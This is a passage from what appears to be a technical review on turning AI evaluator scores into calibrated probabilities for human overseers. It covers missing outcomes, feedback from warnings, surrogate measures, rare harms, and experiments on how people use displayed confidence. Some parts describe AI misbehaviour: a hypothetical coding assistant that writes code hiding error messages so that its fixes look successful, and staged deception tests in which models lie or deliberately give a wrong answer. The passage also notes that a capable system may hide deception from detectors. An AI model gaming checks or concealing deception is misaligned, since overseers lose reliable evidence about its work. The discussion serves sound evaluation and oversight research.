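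Releasing some withheld outputs at random requires no such assumptions. Suppose 1,000 outputs have this score, and overseers release 500, of which 400 succeed. The engineer draws 50 of the other 500 at random and releases them as well, and 25 succeed. Each of the 50 represents ten withheld outputs, so her estimate for the score is

(400 + 10 × 25)/1,000 = 65%,

with a standard error of just under 4 points. The price is 25 failures that overseers would have prevented. For code, she can usually avoid this price by running the tests on a withheld fix without merging it. For loans or medical advice she can't, and she may have to limit random release to cases where a failure would do little damage. The range then stays wide for the rest.

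Outcomes can also be missing for work that an evaluator approves. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) studies a rule for changes to a product built on a language model. The team ships a change immediately if its offline score improves enough, drops it if the score falls enough, and otherwise runs an A/B test, which compares the old and new versions on randomly chosen users. Because the rule depends only on a recorded score, the team can extend the curve relating scores to outcomes from the tested changes to the shipped ones. However, the team can't tell from its records whether the curve bends at scores where it runs no tests.

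Schultzberg simulated a team whose largest score improvements stopped helping users partway through. Without further checks, 31% of the shipped changes brought no benefit or did harm, although the rule was supposed to limit this to 10%. A monitor on the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs. When the team also tested a random 40% of the changes it would otherwise have shipped unchecked, the monitor detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically within four rounds of decisions. A 40% audit rate is high, but these tests can run while the change ships, so they use some user traffic without delaying the change.

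### Warnings that change the outcome

Suppose a score means that a fix has a 70% risk of failing in production if nobody repairs it. Warned of this risk, overseers repair three quarters of the fixes with this score, chosen at random, and every repair works. The remaining quarter fail 70% of the time, so 17.5% of all the fixes with this score fail. If the engineer refits the map on these records, the same score will mean a 17.5% risk, and overseers will stop repairing these fixes even though they still have a 70% risk of failing without repair.

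Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Medicine has many examples. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, fewer patients deteriorate, and the model then seems to have overestimated the risk. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, give an example in which a score correctly identifies a drug that leads to emergency admissions, so doctors take patients off the drug. A new score fitted to the patients' original prescriptions and later admissions would underestimate the drug's danger.

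Liley and colleagues also found that if developers keep refitting on only the latest records, and people always intervene more when the stated risk is higher, the stated risk either settles at one value or ends up alternating between two. If overseers in the example repair three quarters of the fixes when the stated risk is above 50% and none otherwise, the stated risk alternates forever between 70% and 17.5%.

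The stated risk settles if overseers react more gradually. Suppose they repair a share of the fixes equal to the stated risk ρ. The next refit then gives

ρ′ = 0.7(1 − ρ),

so the stated risk goes from 70% to 21%, then to 55%, 31% and eventually 41%. At that point overseers repair 41% of the fixes and 41% fail, so the map is perfectly calibrated. Perdomo and colleagues call this performative stability, which means that predictions match the outcomes that follow from acting on them. But when the map still gave the original 70%, overseers repaired 70% of the fixes and only 21% failed. Refitting until the number was right almost doubled the failures.

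Calibration after deployment can therefore be a bad sign. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that a model which is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it doesn't lead to better treatment decisions. If its predictions match the outcomes at both times, either the doctors didn't change what they do or the changes made no difference. For the same reason, an alarm from the engineer's monthly check can be good news. If she expected 140 failures among 200 fixes and found 35, the overseers may have prevented the other 105.

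Feedback can also make a wrong prediction look right. If overseers stop an agent whenever its predicted chance of finishing a task falls below 20%, and the records count every stopped task as a failure, the map's low predictions for those tasks will all seem right. The next refit will push those probabilities towards zero.

The engineer needs a log of interventions to separate the evaluator's errors from the effects of its warnings. For each case, it should record the score the overseer saw, the action the overseer took, and the work before and after. If the work is code, the engineer can run the tests on the version from before the repair to find out whether it would have failed. Without such a test, the engineer might use only the fixes that nobody repaired. This works in the example because overseers chose at random, but in practice they probably repair the worst fixes first, which brings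 back the selective labels problem. Liley and colleagues discuss more complex models of the interventions, a held-out set of cases, and controlled interventions as remedies. A held-out set is the simplest, but it means leaving some risky cases alone, which is hard to justify if the failures are serious.

With a log, the engineer can estimate two different probabilities and must choose which to display. The label "risk of failure" is ambiguous because it fits both. The risk if nothing is done, here 70%, is the right one for an overseer deciding whether to repair a fix. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) recommends this target for predictions that guide decisions, partly because it can avoid retraining whenever people change how they respond. The risk under current practice, 17.5%, is the right one for a manager deciding how many support staff to have on call.

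Some researchers accept the feedback and try to control it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, propose recalibrating repeatedly, with guarantees that a chosen measure of risk stays under control throughout. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) considers the harder case in which the model's threshold also determines which outcomes anyone sees. The size of the feedback depends on how overseers of AI systems change their behaviour when a displayed probability changes, which is mostly unknown.

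### Outcomes that arrive late

If success means that a fix runs for 90 days without causing a crash, the newest usable outcomes are three months old. Counting newer fixes as successes because they haven't caused a crash yet would make the map's success probabilities too high. Instead, the engineer can use early measures that predict the late outcome, such as error messages in the first week. These measures are called surrogate outcomes, and a prediction of the late outcome from one or more of them is called a surrogate index.

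Suppose that with the current coding assistant, 80% of fixes have a quiet first week, without errors. Of these, 95% last 90 days, compared with 40% of the others. The overall chance of lasting 90 days is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 84%.

If 90% of a new assistant's fixes have a quiet first week, the index predicts that 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 89.5% of its fixes will last. The engineer gets this figure after a week instead of three months.

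*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the three assumptions behind such a prediction. First, the comparison between the assistants must be fair, for example because the company assigned bugs to them at random. Second, the relation between early and late outcomes must be the same in the old data as in the new. The third assumption, which statisticians call surrogacy, is that once we know the early measures and the recorded facts about the bug, knowing which assistant wrote the fix does not further help us predict the late outcome.

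Surrogacy would fail if the new assistant had learned to write code that hides error messages, because the first weeks after a fix would be quiet whether or not the fix worked. If only 70% of its quiet fixes lasted 90 days, the true share of all its fixes lasting that long would be 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 67%. The early measure would rise from 80% to 90% while the late outcome fell from 84% to 67%, a reversal known as the surrogate paradox.

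*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that an unrecorded common cause can break the condition even without any such trick. A fix can have a quiet first week because it is good or because hardly anyone uses that part of the program. Low use will more often be the reason when the fix comes from a weak assistant. If the engineer has no record of how much people use each part, knowing which assistant wrote a quiet fix still helps to predict whether it will crash later.

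Companies often use a simpler method. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects experience from industry, reports that some teams multiply the short-run effect on a metric by a conversion factor and treat the result as the long-run effect. Whether this works depends on how well early effects have predicted late ones over many past changes. Agreement within a single experiment isn't enough. Schultzberg proves this with an example in which the entire effect of every change passes through an early measure, but a higher value of that measure helps users in half of the changes and harms them in the other half. A rise in the early measure therefore doesn't predict whether the next change will help or harm users.

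Pooling different kinds of change can make a useless early measure look predictive. Schultzberg constructs two kinds of change, one with higher average effects on both the early measure and the outcome. The early measure is useless for predicting the outcome within either kind, but pooling them gives a squared correlation of 0.81.

He also tried the method on 183 headline changes from Upworthy, a website that tested its headlines on readers. An LLM judge rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. The ratings were precise, but changes in them explained only about 2% of the variation in the effects on clicks. The fitted rule would have approved a headline without a test only if its rating improved by 134 points, which is more than the 100-point scale allows. The weak relation is unsurprising because the judge rated clarity and the outcome was clicks. A judge that rated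 the appeal of a headline might have done better.

The best protection is to wait for the real outcome in a random sample of cases from each new assistant. Landesberg and Narayan's audit of LLM judges works the same way. For the adversarial system that failed the audit, the map overestimated quality by 0.31 on average, which is large enough for a small sample to reveal. But their reference labels came from GPT-5 and were available immediately. An audit of 90-day outcomes takes 90 days, and by then the company may have replaced the assistant again.

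### Harms too rare to count

Suppose an engineer checks 3,000 independent outputs and finds no serious harm. If the true harm rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.1%. So her data are still compatible with a harm rate of one in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 harmful outputs a day in a system that produces a million. To lower this upper limit to one in a million, she would need about three million outputs with no serious harm. She also can't fit a map from scores to probabilities, because she has no scores for harmful outputs.

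*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that some prompts produce a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more samples. Its method steers the model towards harmful answers and then corrects for the steering, which gave estimates with 5% of the samples that plain counting needs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how likely each prompt is to produce the unwanted behaviour. The highest such probability in a set of prompts grows predictably with the size of the set, so they can extend this trend to larger sets. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested.

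All these estimates depend on the prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) found that its estimates varied substantially between prompt distributions as well as between models. If real users or attackers write prompts that differ from those tested, the true rate may be far from the estimate. Deliberately searching for failures doesn't provide a rate either, because finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability (*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, 2026).

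### Staged tests of deception detectors

Developers who want a score for deception or misconduct by an AI system usually have few real cases, so they stage some. Suppose a detector flags 90% of staged deceptive transcripts and 1% of honest ones. It separates the two groups well, but the probability that a flagged transcript is deceptive also depends on how common deception is in real use, which nobody knows.

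| Real transcripts that are deceptive | Detector flags 90% of them | Detector flags 10% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.01% |

*Chance that a flagged transcript is deceptive, if the detector also flags 1% of honest transcripts*

The right-hand column allows for real deception being harder to spot than staged deception. The figures differ by a factor of more than 800, and the developers can't determine from the staged test which one applies.

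Even the labels on staged cases are doubtful. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. In one test from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described the agent's posture and expression, as if writing fiction. When the team showed Gemini prompts from MASK and asked who had probably written them, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

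In another test, a user said that a correct answer to a multiple-choice virology question would help him build a biological weapon, and asked for just the letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt his plan. A simple labelling rule would count the wrong letter as deception, even though the model had said what it was doing.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. Labels based on a model's written reasoning are fairly clear when the model states an intention to deceive, but a detector tested only on such cases may miss deception that the model doesn't write down. They also consider cases from real use and models trained to deceive, and expect both to have similar difficulties. A good result on staged cases is therefore evidence that the detector can rank similar cases, but weaker evidence about a capable system that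 hides its intentions. In neither case does it give the probability of deception in deployment.

### Choosing what to show

An overseer should see a single probability only if the engineer has outcomes from a random sample of the cases that arise in use, including those that people would normally withhold or repair. If some outcomes are missing, the engineer should show a range of probabilities and the assumptions behind it. Even a wide range can be enough to make a decision. If the range is 40% to 90%, as in the first example, an overseer who needs at least a 95% chance of success can reject the output, and one who needs only 30% can accept it. An overseer who needs 80% has to check the output herself.

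If a harm has never occurred in the sample, the engineer can give an upper limit on its rate for the whole group, such as "no cases in 3,000, so probably below 0.1%". She shouldn't apply that limit to a single output with an unusually high score, because its risk could be much greater.

If only staged tests support the score, an overseer can justify at most a rank or a category. Landesberg and Narayan make a similar distinction for whole systems, where claims about which system is better need less support than claims about how good each one is. A deception detector could mark the 20 highest-scoring transcripts each day as "review first". This label describes what the overseer should do, and the number of transcripts marked depends on how many she has time to read. "High risk" would suggest a probability that nobody has measured. She should also review some randomly chosen transcripts, since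 these may eventually supply the missing rate.

If nobody has tested the ranking on cases like the current one, or the system has trained against the score since that test, the engineer should show no number and send the case to a person or a direct test.

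## Experiments on whether calibrated numbers improve people's decisions

An overseer who sees a calibrated probability can still misread it, ignore it or follow it when she shouldn't. Several teams have run experiments on this, variously measuring understanding, trust, reliance and decision quality. An engineer who sees 62% beside a code fix understands the number if she expects about 62 out of 100 such fixes to pass. Her trust is how far she says she trusts the evaluator, and her reliance is how often she acts on its advice. The quality of her decisions depends on how many broken fixes she merges and how many good ones she rejects. Seeing a percentage might lead her to rely on the evaluator more and therefore merge more broken fixes.

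Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) ran an early experiment on showing people an AI's confidence in each prediction. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants were more likely to trust predictions with a confidence above 80% and more sceptical of those below 60%. So the numbers helped people adjust their trust from case to case. But *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) reports that they weren't enough to improve the joint decisions, partly because improvement depends on whether the person knows something the AI doesn't.

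If an AI is right on 55% of its low-confidence cases, a person who spots these cases and decides them herself improves the results only if she gets more than 55% of them right. If they are just as hard for her, she makes as many mistakes as the AI, though different ones. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers point out that most studies of displayed confidence used an AI that was more accurate than the people it assisted, which leaves people less room to improve on its decisions.

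### Confidence set too high or too low

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. For each photo, participants chose a city, saw the AI's choice with a confidence percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was a script that was right on 70% of the photos. In the first experiment, 126 participants were randomly split into three groups of 42 that differed only in the AI's average confidence (60%, 70% or 80%). Everyone practised on ten photos and then judged 30 more, without ever learning the right answers. These figures come from the 2024 version of the paper, which the team has since revised.

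| AI's average confidence | Switched to the AI's answer | Gained from right advice | Lost, mostly to wrong advice | Net rise in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 11.7 points | 5.2 points | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 18.9 points | 7.0 points | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 18.7 points | 11.5 points | 7.2 points |

The switching rate apparently counts only photos on which the person had first chosen a different city from the AI. The two middle columns are calculated from the paper's other rates. For example, the AI was right on 70% of all photos, and people in the calibrated group switched to its answer on 27% of those, which added 0.27 × 70 = 18.9 percentage points to their accuracy. Their accuracy rose by 11.9 points overall, so other changes of answer lowered it by about 7 points, mostly when people gave up a right answer for the AI's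 wrong one.

People took more bad advice from the overconfident AI, but no more good advice, and they left good advice from the underconfident AI unused. Across 30 photos, people with the calibrated AI got about 3.6 more right than they would have alone, compared with about two more in the other groups. Given the spread within the groups, the calibrated AI could have improved accuracy by 1 to 8 percentage points more than the overconfident AI, and by 2 to 9 points more than the underconfident one. People were right on about 65% of these photos without help, so the calibrated group would have got about 77% right, better than either the person or the AI alone.

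These results make sense if people compare the AI's confidence with their own. Someone who is 75% sure of Chicago should keep that answer when an AI with a 70% chance of being right picks New York. If the display overstates that chance as 80%, she switches. Her own 75% must also be accurate for the comparison to work. *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people gained more from AI help if they were well calibrated about their own ability. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *As Confidence Aligns* that people's self-confidence moves towards the AI's confidence, so the two numbers aren't independent.

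Few people noticed the miscalibration. After the practice photos, participants said whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 29% of the underconfident group and 26% of the overconfident group chose correctly, fewer than the third expected from guessing. Most thought the confidence was about right, and their trust in the AI was no different from the calibrated group's. But ten photos gave them little evidence. Even someone who knew all the right answers would have had to detect a 10-point gap, when the standard error of a 70% success rate over ten photos is about 14 points.

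### Telling people about the miscalibration

In a second experiment with another 126 people, the team told participants before the practice photos whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Participants also learned the right answers during practice, though not during the 30 photos that counted. This time, 76% of the underconfident group and 74% of the overconfident group described the AI's confidence correctly. They had already read the answer and ticked a box to confirm that they understood it, so these results are less impressive than they sound.

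The warnings changed people's behaviour but hardly changed their accuracy. Advice from the overconfident AI raised accuracy by 8.0 points, compared with 7.0 for the underconfident AI and 12.5 for the calibrated one. People who knew that the AI was overconfident switched to its answer 46% of the time, down from 70% in the first experiment. By the same calculation as before, their losses from bad advice fell from 11.5 points to 5.7, but their gains from good advice also fell, from 18.7 to 13.7.

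Participants who saw the warning seem to have concluded that an AI with bad confidence scores also gives bad answers. On a seven-point scale, the warning lowered trust in the accuracy of the overconfident AI's predictions from 5.2 to 4.4, although the AI was right equally often. It also lowered trust in the underconfident AI from 5.0 to 4.4, even though it implied that this AI was better than its numbers suggested. The wording may have contributed, because its example of overconfidence was an AI that states 90% and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one.

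These results don't rule out that warnings work. The overconfident group did 0.8 points better with the warning, with a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so the true benefit could be as large as 4 points. That would close most of the gap with the calibrated AI. The team also ran one experiment after the other, so it didn't randomly assign people to receive a warning.

Li and colleagues define calibration by averages, which is a more basic limit. An AI that is right 70% of the time counts as calibrated if its average confidence is 70%, even if the individual percentages vary at random between 55% and 85%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the overall level of confidence matters, but it doesn't test whether people benefit when answers given 60% confidence are right 60% of the time and those given 80% are right 80% of the time.

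### Labels that point the right or the wrong way

Fregosi and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. As in the photo task, participants answered alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answers. The puzzles were hard enough that people in a pilot solved only about 26% of them, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The AI was again a script, and it was right on ten of the 20 puzzles. Its confidence was shown as high, medium or low because people disagree about how much confidence a percentage expresses. For example, 75% has counted as high confidence in one study and medium in another.

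After people saw the advice, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles with what the paper calls calibrated confidence and by 2 points on the seven with miscalibrated confidence. The other five puzzles had a medium label.

"Calibrated" has a different meaning here, so these figures may not make a stronger case for calibration than the photo experiment, even though they seem to. Advice counted as calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and as miscalibrated if it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. If "high" means an 80% chance of being right, a perfectly calibrated AI would be wrong in one of every five cases with that label, and the study would count each of those mistakes as miscalibrated.

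The experiment varied something closer to discrimination than to calibration. The label separated right from wrong advice perfectly on the first set of puzzles and was completely reversed on the second. No recalibration of a real evaluator could turn one into the other, so an engineer shouldn't expect anything like an 18-point improvement from fitting a calibration map.

Each participant saw both kinds of advice mixed together. Of the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, the label pointed the right way on eight and the wrong way on seven, so nobody worked with a well-calibrated AI. The study is still informative about how people react to a label they have little reason to believe.

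Correct advice with a low label was the larger problem. The paper measures conservatism bias with an odds ratio that is above 1 when people who start with a wrong answer reject correct advice more often than they accept it. The ratio was 6.3 for miscalibrated advice and 0.5 for calibrated advice. It was 1.4 for advice with a medium label, so people rejected correct advice more often than not even then. A similar ratio for automation bias compares how often people give up a correct answer for wrong advice with how often they keep it. This ratio was 0.46 when the wrong advice had a high label and 0.14 when it had a low one, so people who had solved a puzzle usually kept their answer in both cases.

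Participants' opinion of the AI depended more on how confident it appeared than on whether that confidence was accurate. On a four-point scale of usefulness, they rated advice shown with high confidence 2.5 on average and advice shown with low confidence 1.9. Advice with calibrated confidence averaged 2.2, compared with 2.1 for advice with miscalibrated confidence. A developer who judged a display by these ratings would be tempted to show high confidence everywhere.

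The fixed script is also a problem because everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, with the same advice and labels, so each puzzle appeared in only one condition. If the eight "calibrated" puzzles happened to have more persuasive right answers, accuracy would have risen more on them whatever the labels. The result also depends on how many puzzles in each set came with correct advice, since accuracy can rise only on those. The paper's 95% interval for the 20-point gain, 18 to 23 points, is narrow because 184 people took part, but it doesn't account for the small number of puzzles. Showing each puzzle with different labels to different people would have separated the effect of the labels from that of the puzzles.

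### A network's output before and after calibration

Nizri and colleagues come closest to testing the calibration map itself. They trained one neural network to predict rain in Australia and another to predict whether borrowers would repay loans, then fitted isotonic regression to each network's output. This reduced the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. Some participants saw the original probabilities and others saw the calibrated ones.

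In the rain experiment, 150 people each saw 20 forecasts and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the loan experiment, 175 people each rated how likely they were to approve 20 loans, first from the application alone and then with the network's prediction. After every case, they learned what had happened and rated their trust in the model. Each experiment compared five displays, with 30 people per display for rain and 35 for loans.

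Calibration made almost no difference to trust or to the correlation between the displayed probabilities and people's ratings. With calibrated probabilities, the correlation was slightly higher for rain and slightly lower for loans. The paper shows the correlations only in charts, without exact effect sizes.

The team also tried a correction based on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options. According to this theory, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. The usual formula for the weight of a probability p is

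w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where a smaller γ means a stronger distortion. The team used γ = 0.71, an estimate for Americans from an international survey. To cancel the distortion, they displayed each probability after applying an approximate inverse,

p^(1/γ) / (p^(1/γ) + (1 − p)^(1/γ))^(1/γ).

| Calibrated probability | How it feels, according to the theory | What the corrected display shows |
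|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 5% |
| 30% | 33% | 26% |
| 50% | 46% | 56% |
| 70% | 60% | 85% |
| 90% | 79% | 99.8% |

The approximation is off by only about one percentage point on average, but by more at high probabilities. As printed, it gives more than 100% for any calibrated probability above about 91%, so the display presumably capped values at 100%.

In both experiments, people's ratings followed the displayed probabilities more closely when these were calibrated and then given this correction than when they were only calibrated or left unchanged, and the differences were statistically significant. Applying the correction to uncalibrated probabilities helped significantly only for rain. Reported trust didn't change. In a short conference version, Nizri and colleagues (2026) call the correction "crucial" for increasing the correlation.

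### Why following the number isn't deciding well

Correlation is a poor way to detect the benefits of calibration. If a network's probabilities were all 9 points too high, subtracting 9 from each would make them right, but their correlation with people's ratings could stay the same, because adding a constant to one variable doesn't change a correlation. More generally, a calibration map that is increasing keeps the forecasts in the same order, so if people cancel picnics more readily at higher percentages, the correlation between forecasts and decisions will be similar before and after calibration. The study could have found no effect even if calibration had prevented many needless cancellations.

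The prospect-theory correction may have succeeded for a reason unrelated to prospect theory. It pushes probabilities towards 0 and 100%, which increases their spread. Suppose that probabilities with a standard deviation of 20 points have a correlation of 0.60 with people's ratings. If the standard deviation grows to 30 points and people respond to each point as before, with the same amount of random variation, the correlation rises to 0.75 even though nobody reads the numbers more accurately.

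The fifth display in each experiment was meant to rule out such effects. It showed people probabilities like the corrected ones, followed by random outcomes. The correlation was lower, so the spread alone can't explain everything. However, people in this group could learn from the outcomes that the forecasts were worthless, so they had good reason to ignore them. A better comparison would use another formula, unrelated to prospect theory, that stretches accurate forecasts by the same amount.

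Participants in the loan experiment earned or lost money based on their ratings, which gave a direct measure of decision quality. A rating of 5 earned 10 cents if the borrower repaid and cost 10 cents otherwise, and a rating of 4 earned or cost 5 cents. Ratings of 1 and 2 had the reverse payoffs. The average bonus was 31 cents out of a possible $2.00, but the paper doesn't compare bonuses between the displays, only trust and correlation.

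Those payments also show that people can follow a forecast more closely and yet use it less well. If a loan has a 60% chance of repayment, a rating of 5 earns 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 cents on average, and a rating of 4 earns 1 cent. The best strategy is to give a 5 to every loan above 50% and a 1 to every loan below. If the probabilities were evenly spread, these ratings would have a correlation of about 0.87 with the forecasts. Ratings that rose gradually from 1 to 5 with the probability of repayment would have a higher correlation but earn less.

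The corrected numbers are also no longer calibrated. A fix with a 70% chance of passing appears as 85%, so an engineer who compares the display with a written threshold of 80% would merge it by mistake. The correction helps only if people distort probabilities as the formula assumes, and the team used a general estimate of γ instead of measuring it for these tasks. This approach resembles the deliberately exaggerated confidence described in Stanford HAI's *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance*.

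### Learning a distorted scale from feedback

People may not need calibrated numbers if they can learn to correct bad ones. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people 50 rounds of practice at making such corrections. In each round, participants watched coloured dots for a second, saw which colour the AI had picked as having more dots and its confidence, and said whether the AI was right. They then immediately learned whether it was. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the confidence percentage was the only useful information.

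The AI was right half the time. In the standard condition, answers with a confidence above 50% were usually right and those below 50% were usually wrong. This boundary was about 75% in the overconfident version and about 25% in the underconfident version. The reversed version gave low confidence to its right answers.

| Condition | Correct judgements, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgements, rounds 41–50 |
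|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people did as well with overconfident and underconfident numbers as with the standard ones. The reversed scale was harder, and 44% of the people who used it never got far above chance, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups.

To describe what people learned, Li and Steyvers fitted the formula

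log(v/(1 − v)) = b + w log(c/(1 − c)),

where c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the chance the participant gives it of being right. This has the same form as logistic scaling on the logit. In the model, people adjust b and w a little after every surprise. They start with b at about 0.60 and w at about 0.69, so a stated 50% initially means about 65% to them, and a stated 10% means about 29%.

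These results seem to contradict the photo experiment, in which people failed to correct for miscalibration even after a warning, but the dot task was much easier to learn. Participants had 50 outcomes to learn from instead of ten, and the AI's confidence separated right from wrong answers so well that an ideal observer could judge 97% of them correctly. Participants also had no opinion of their own to weigh against the AI's, because the sets they compared had equal numbers of dots. The task measured how well people understood the AI's confidence, and it measured decision quality only in the narrow sense of spotting the AI's mistakes.

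The standard condition wasn't statistically calibrated either. According to the published settings, when the AI displayed 60%, it was right about 96% of the time. Participants therefore learned where to place a cut-off, which didn't require the percentages to be accurate. An engineer with raw scores could also learn, after enough fixes, that those scoring above 2.5 are usually safe. But she would need quick feedback, and would have to relearn the cut-off whenever somebody replaced the evaluator.

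### The missing comparison

These experiments all used percentages or confidence labels, and none compared showing people a raw score, such as 3.2, with showing them the matching probability, such as 62%. Nizri and colleagues used a network's raw output, but it was already a probability and was off by less than 10 percentage points on average. Replacing a score that has no obvious meaning with a probability could help much more than calibrating such an output. It could also help less than expected if people learn the raw scale as quickly as participants learned to judge the dots.

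The experiments also treated the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, or let participants decide how bad each was, so they couldn't show whether calibrated probabilities help people adjust their threshold when the losses from those mistakes change.

A direct test would give the same cases and feedback to three groups, one with raw scores, one with calibrated probabilities and one with no numbers. Halfway through, the experimenter would change the losses assigned to mistakes and measure each group's total loss from then on. If results varied between people as much as in the photo experiment, with a standard deviation of about 8 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference in accuracy between two groups would require about 110 people per group, and a study with 42 per group would usually fail to detect it.

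The participants in these four experiments were also members of the public, doing short tasks for small payments or none. Professional overseers usually know more about their cases, which can make a calibrated number harder to use. *Calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions* (2024), a blog post on statistics, argues that when human experts use predictions, calibration is enough for good decisions only in a restricted sense. Suppose an engineer sees 62% and knows that the fix touches a fragile part of the program. She should lower her estimate only if the evaluator's score doesn't already reflect this, because otherwise she would count the same fact twice. Experiments on people without such knowledge can't show how well experts handle this.

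| Experiment | What varied | Main measures | What the design can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, city photos | AI's average confidence, with or without a warning | Understanding, trust, reliance and accuracy | Whether confidence that is 10 points too high or low on average harms decisions | Whether calibration at each level of confidence helps |
| Fregosi and colleagues, logic puzzles | Whether a label matched the correctness of each answer | Reliance, accuracy and perceived usefulness | How people react to helpful and misleading labels | The effect of calibrated percentages, or of fitting a map |
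| Nizri and colleagues, rain and loans | Original, calibrated and stretched probabilities | Trust, and correlation between forecasts and ratings | Whether a display changes how closely people follow it | Whether people decide better |
| Li and Steyvers, coloured dots | Position and direction of the confidence scale | Accuracy in judging whether the AI was right | Whether people can learn a distorted scale from immediate feedback | How people combine the AI's confidence with their own knowledge, or learn from late outcomes |

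## Why a calibrated number can still be misread

An engineer who reads "80%" beside a code fix usually has her own opinion of the fix already. If she doubts it, she has to weigh her doubt against the number, and she can't work out how from calibration alone. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that for some sets of cases, no sensible rule for combining the number with the person's own confidence gives the best decisions, even if the number is perfectly calibrated. A rule is sensible if more confidence, whether the AI's or the person's, never makes the person less willing to accept.

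### When two good opinions don't combine

Suppose an evaluator gives each of 1,000 fixes either 70% or 80%, and the engineer is either doubtful or confident about each one.

| | Evaluator states 70% | Evaluator states 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer is doubtful | 70 of 100 pass | 20 of 100 pass |
| Engineer is confident | 140 of 200 pass | 540 of 600 pass |

The evaluator is perfectly calibrated, since 210 of the 300 fixes it rates at 70% pass, as do 560 of the 700 it rates at 80%. The engineer's judgement is good too, with 85% of the fixes she is confident about passing, compared with 45% of those she doubts. But among the fixes she doubts, those rated 80% pass less often than those rated 70%. This could happen if she mostly doubts fixes to the payment code and the evaluator gives short fixes higher ratings, because short fixes to payment code tend to leave out a necessary check.

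If merging a broken fix is as bad as discarding a good one, she should merge everything except the doubtful fixes marked 80%. That gives 830 right decisions, counting good fixes merged and broken ones discarded. But hardly anyone would adopt this rule, because it merges a doubtful fix marked 70% and discards an equally doubtful one marked 80%. Merging everything gives 770 right decisions. Discarding everything she doubts gives 790, the most any sensible rule can achieve here.

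Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez measure the problem with the maximum alignment error:

MAE = max [P(Y = 1 | A = a, H = h) − P(Y = 1 | A = a′, H = h′)], over all h ≤ h′ and a ≤ a′.

Here Y = 1 is a success, A is the AI's confidence in a success and H is the person's. The formula gives the error, which is the largest amount by which one group's success rate exceeds that of another group in which the AI and the person are both at least as confident. In the table this is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. If the error is zero, some sensible rule is optimal, and if it is small, the best sensible rule can't lose much, although the guarantee is loose. When only accuracy matters, the loss is at most 2.5 times the error, so an error of 0.2 still allows a loss of 50 percentage points.

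The proposed remedy is multicalibration, with groups defined by the person's own confidence. The engineer states her confidence before she sees the number, and each level of confidence has its own map from scores to probabilities. In the example, a doubtful engineer would see 20% instead of 80%, and a confident one would see 90%. The fixes at 70% would stay at 70%. She could then merge everything above 50% and make all 830 right decisions.

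The new number already includes her doubt, so her opinion adds nothing unless she notices something new, and a program could apply the threshold for her. The map fits only people whose doubts mean the same as hers, and it may go out of date because people's self-confidence tends to move towards the AI's. Li and colleagues call this "confidence alignment", which is different from the alignment in this formula.

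To see whether alignment matters in practice, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed existing records of 471 people who answered two-option questions, first alone and then with an AI's advice. The last three columns show the AUC in percent.

| Task | Maximum alignment error | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
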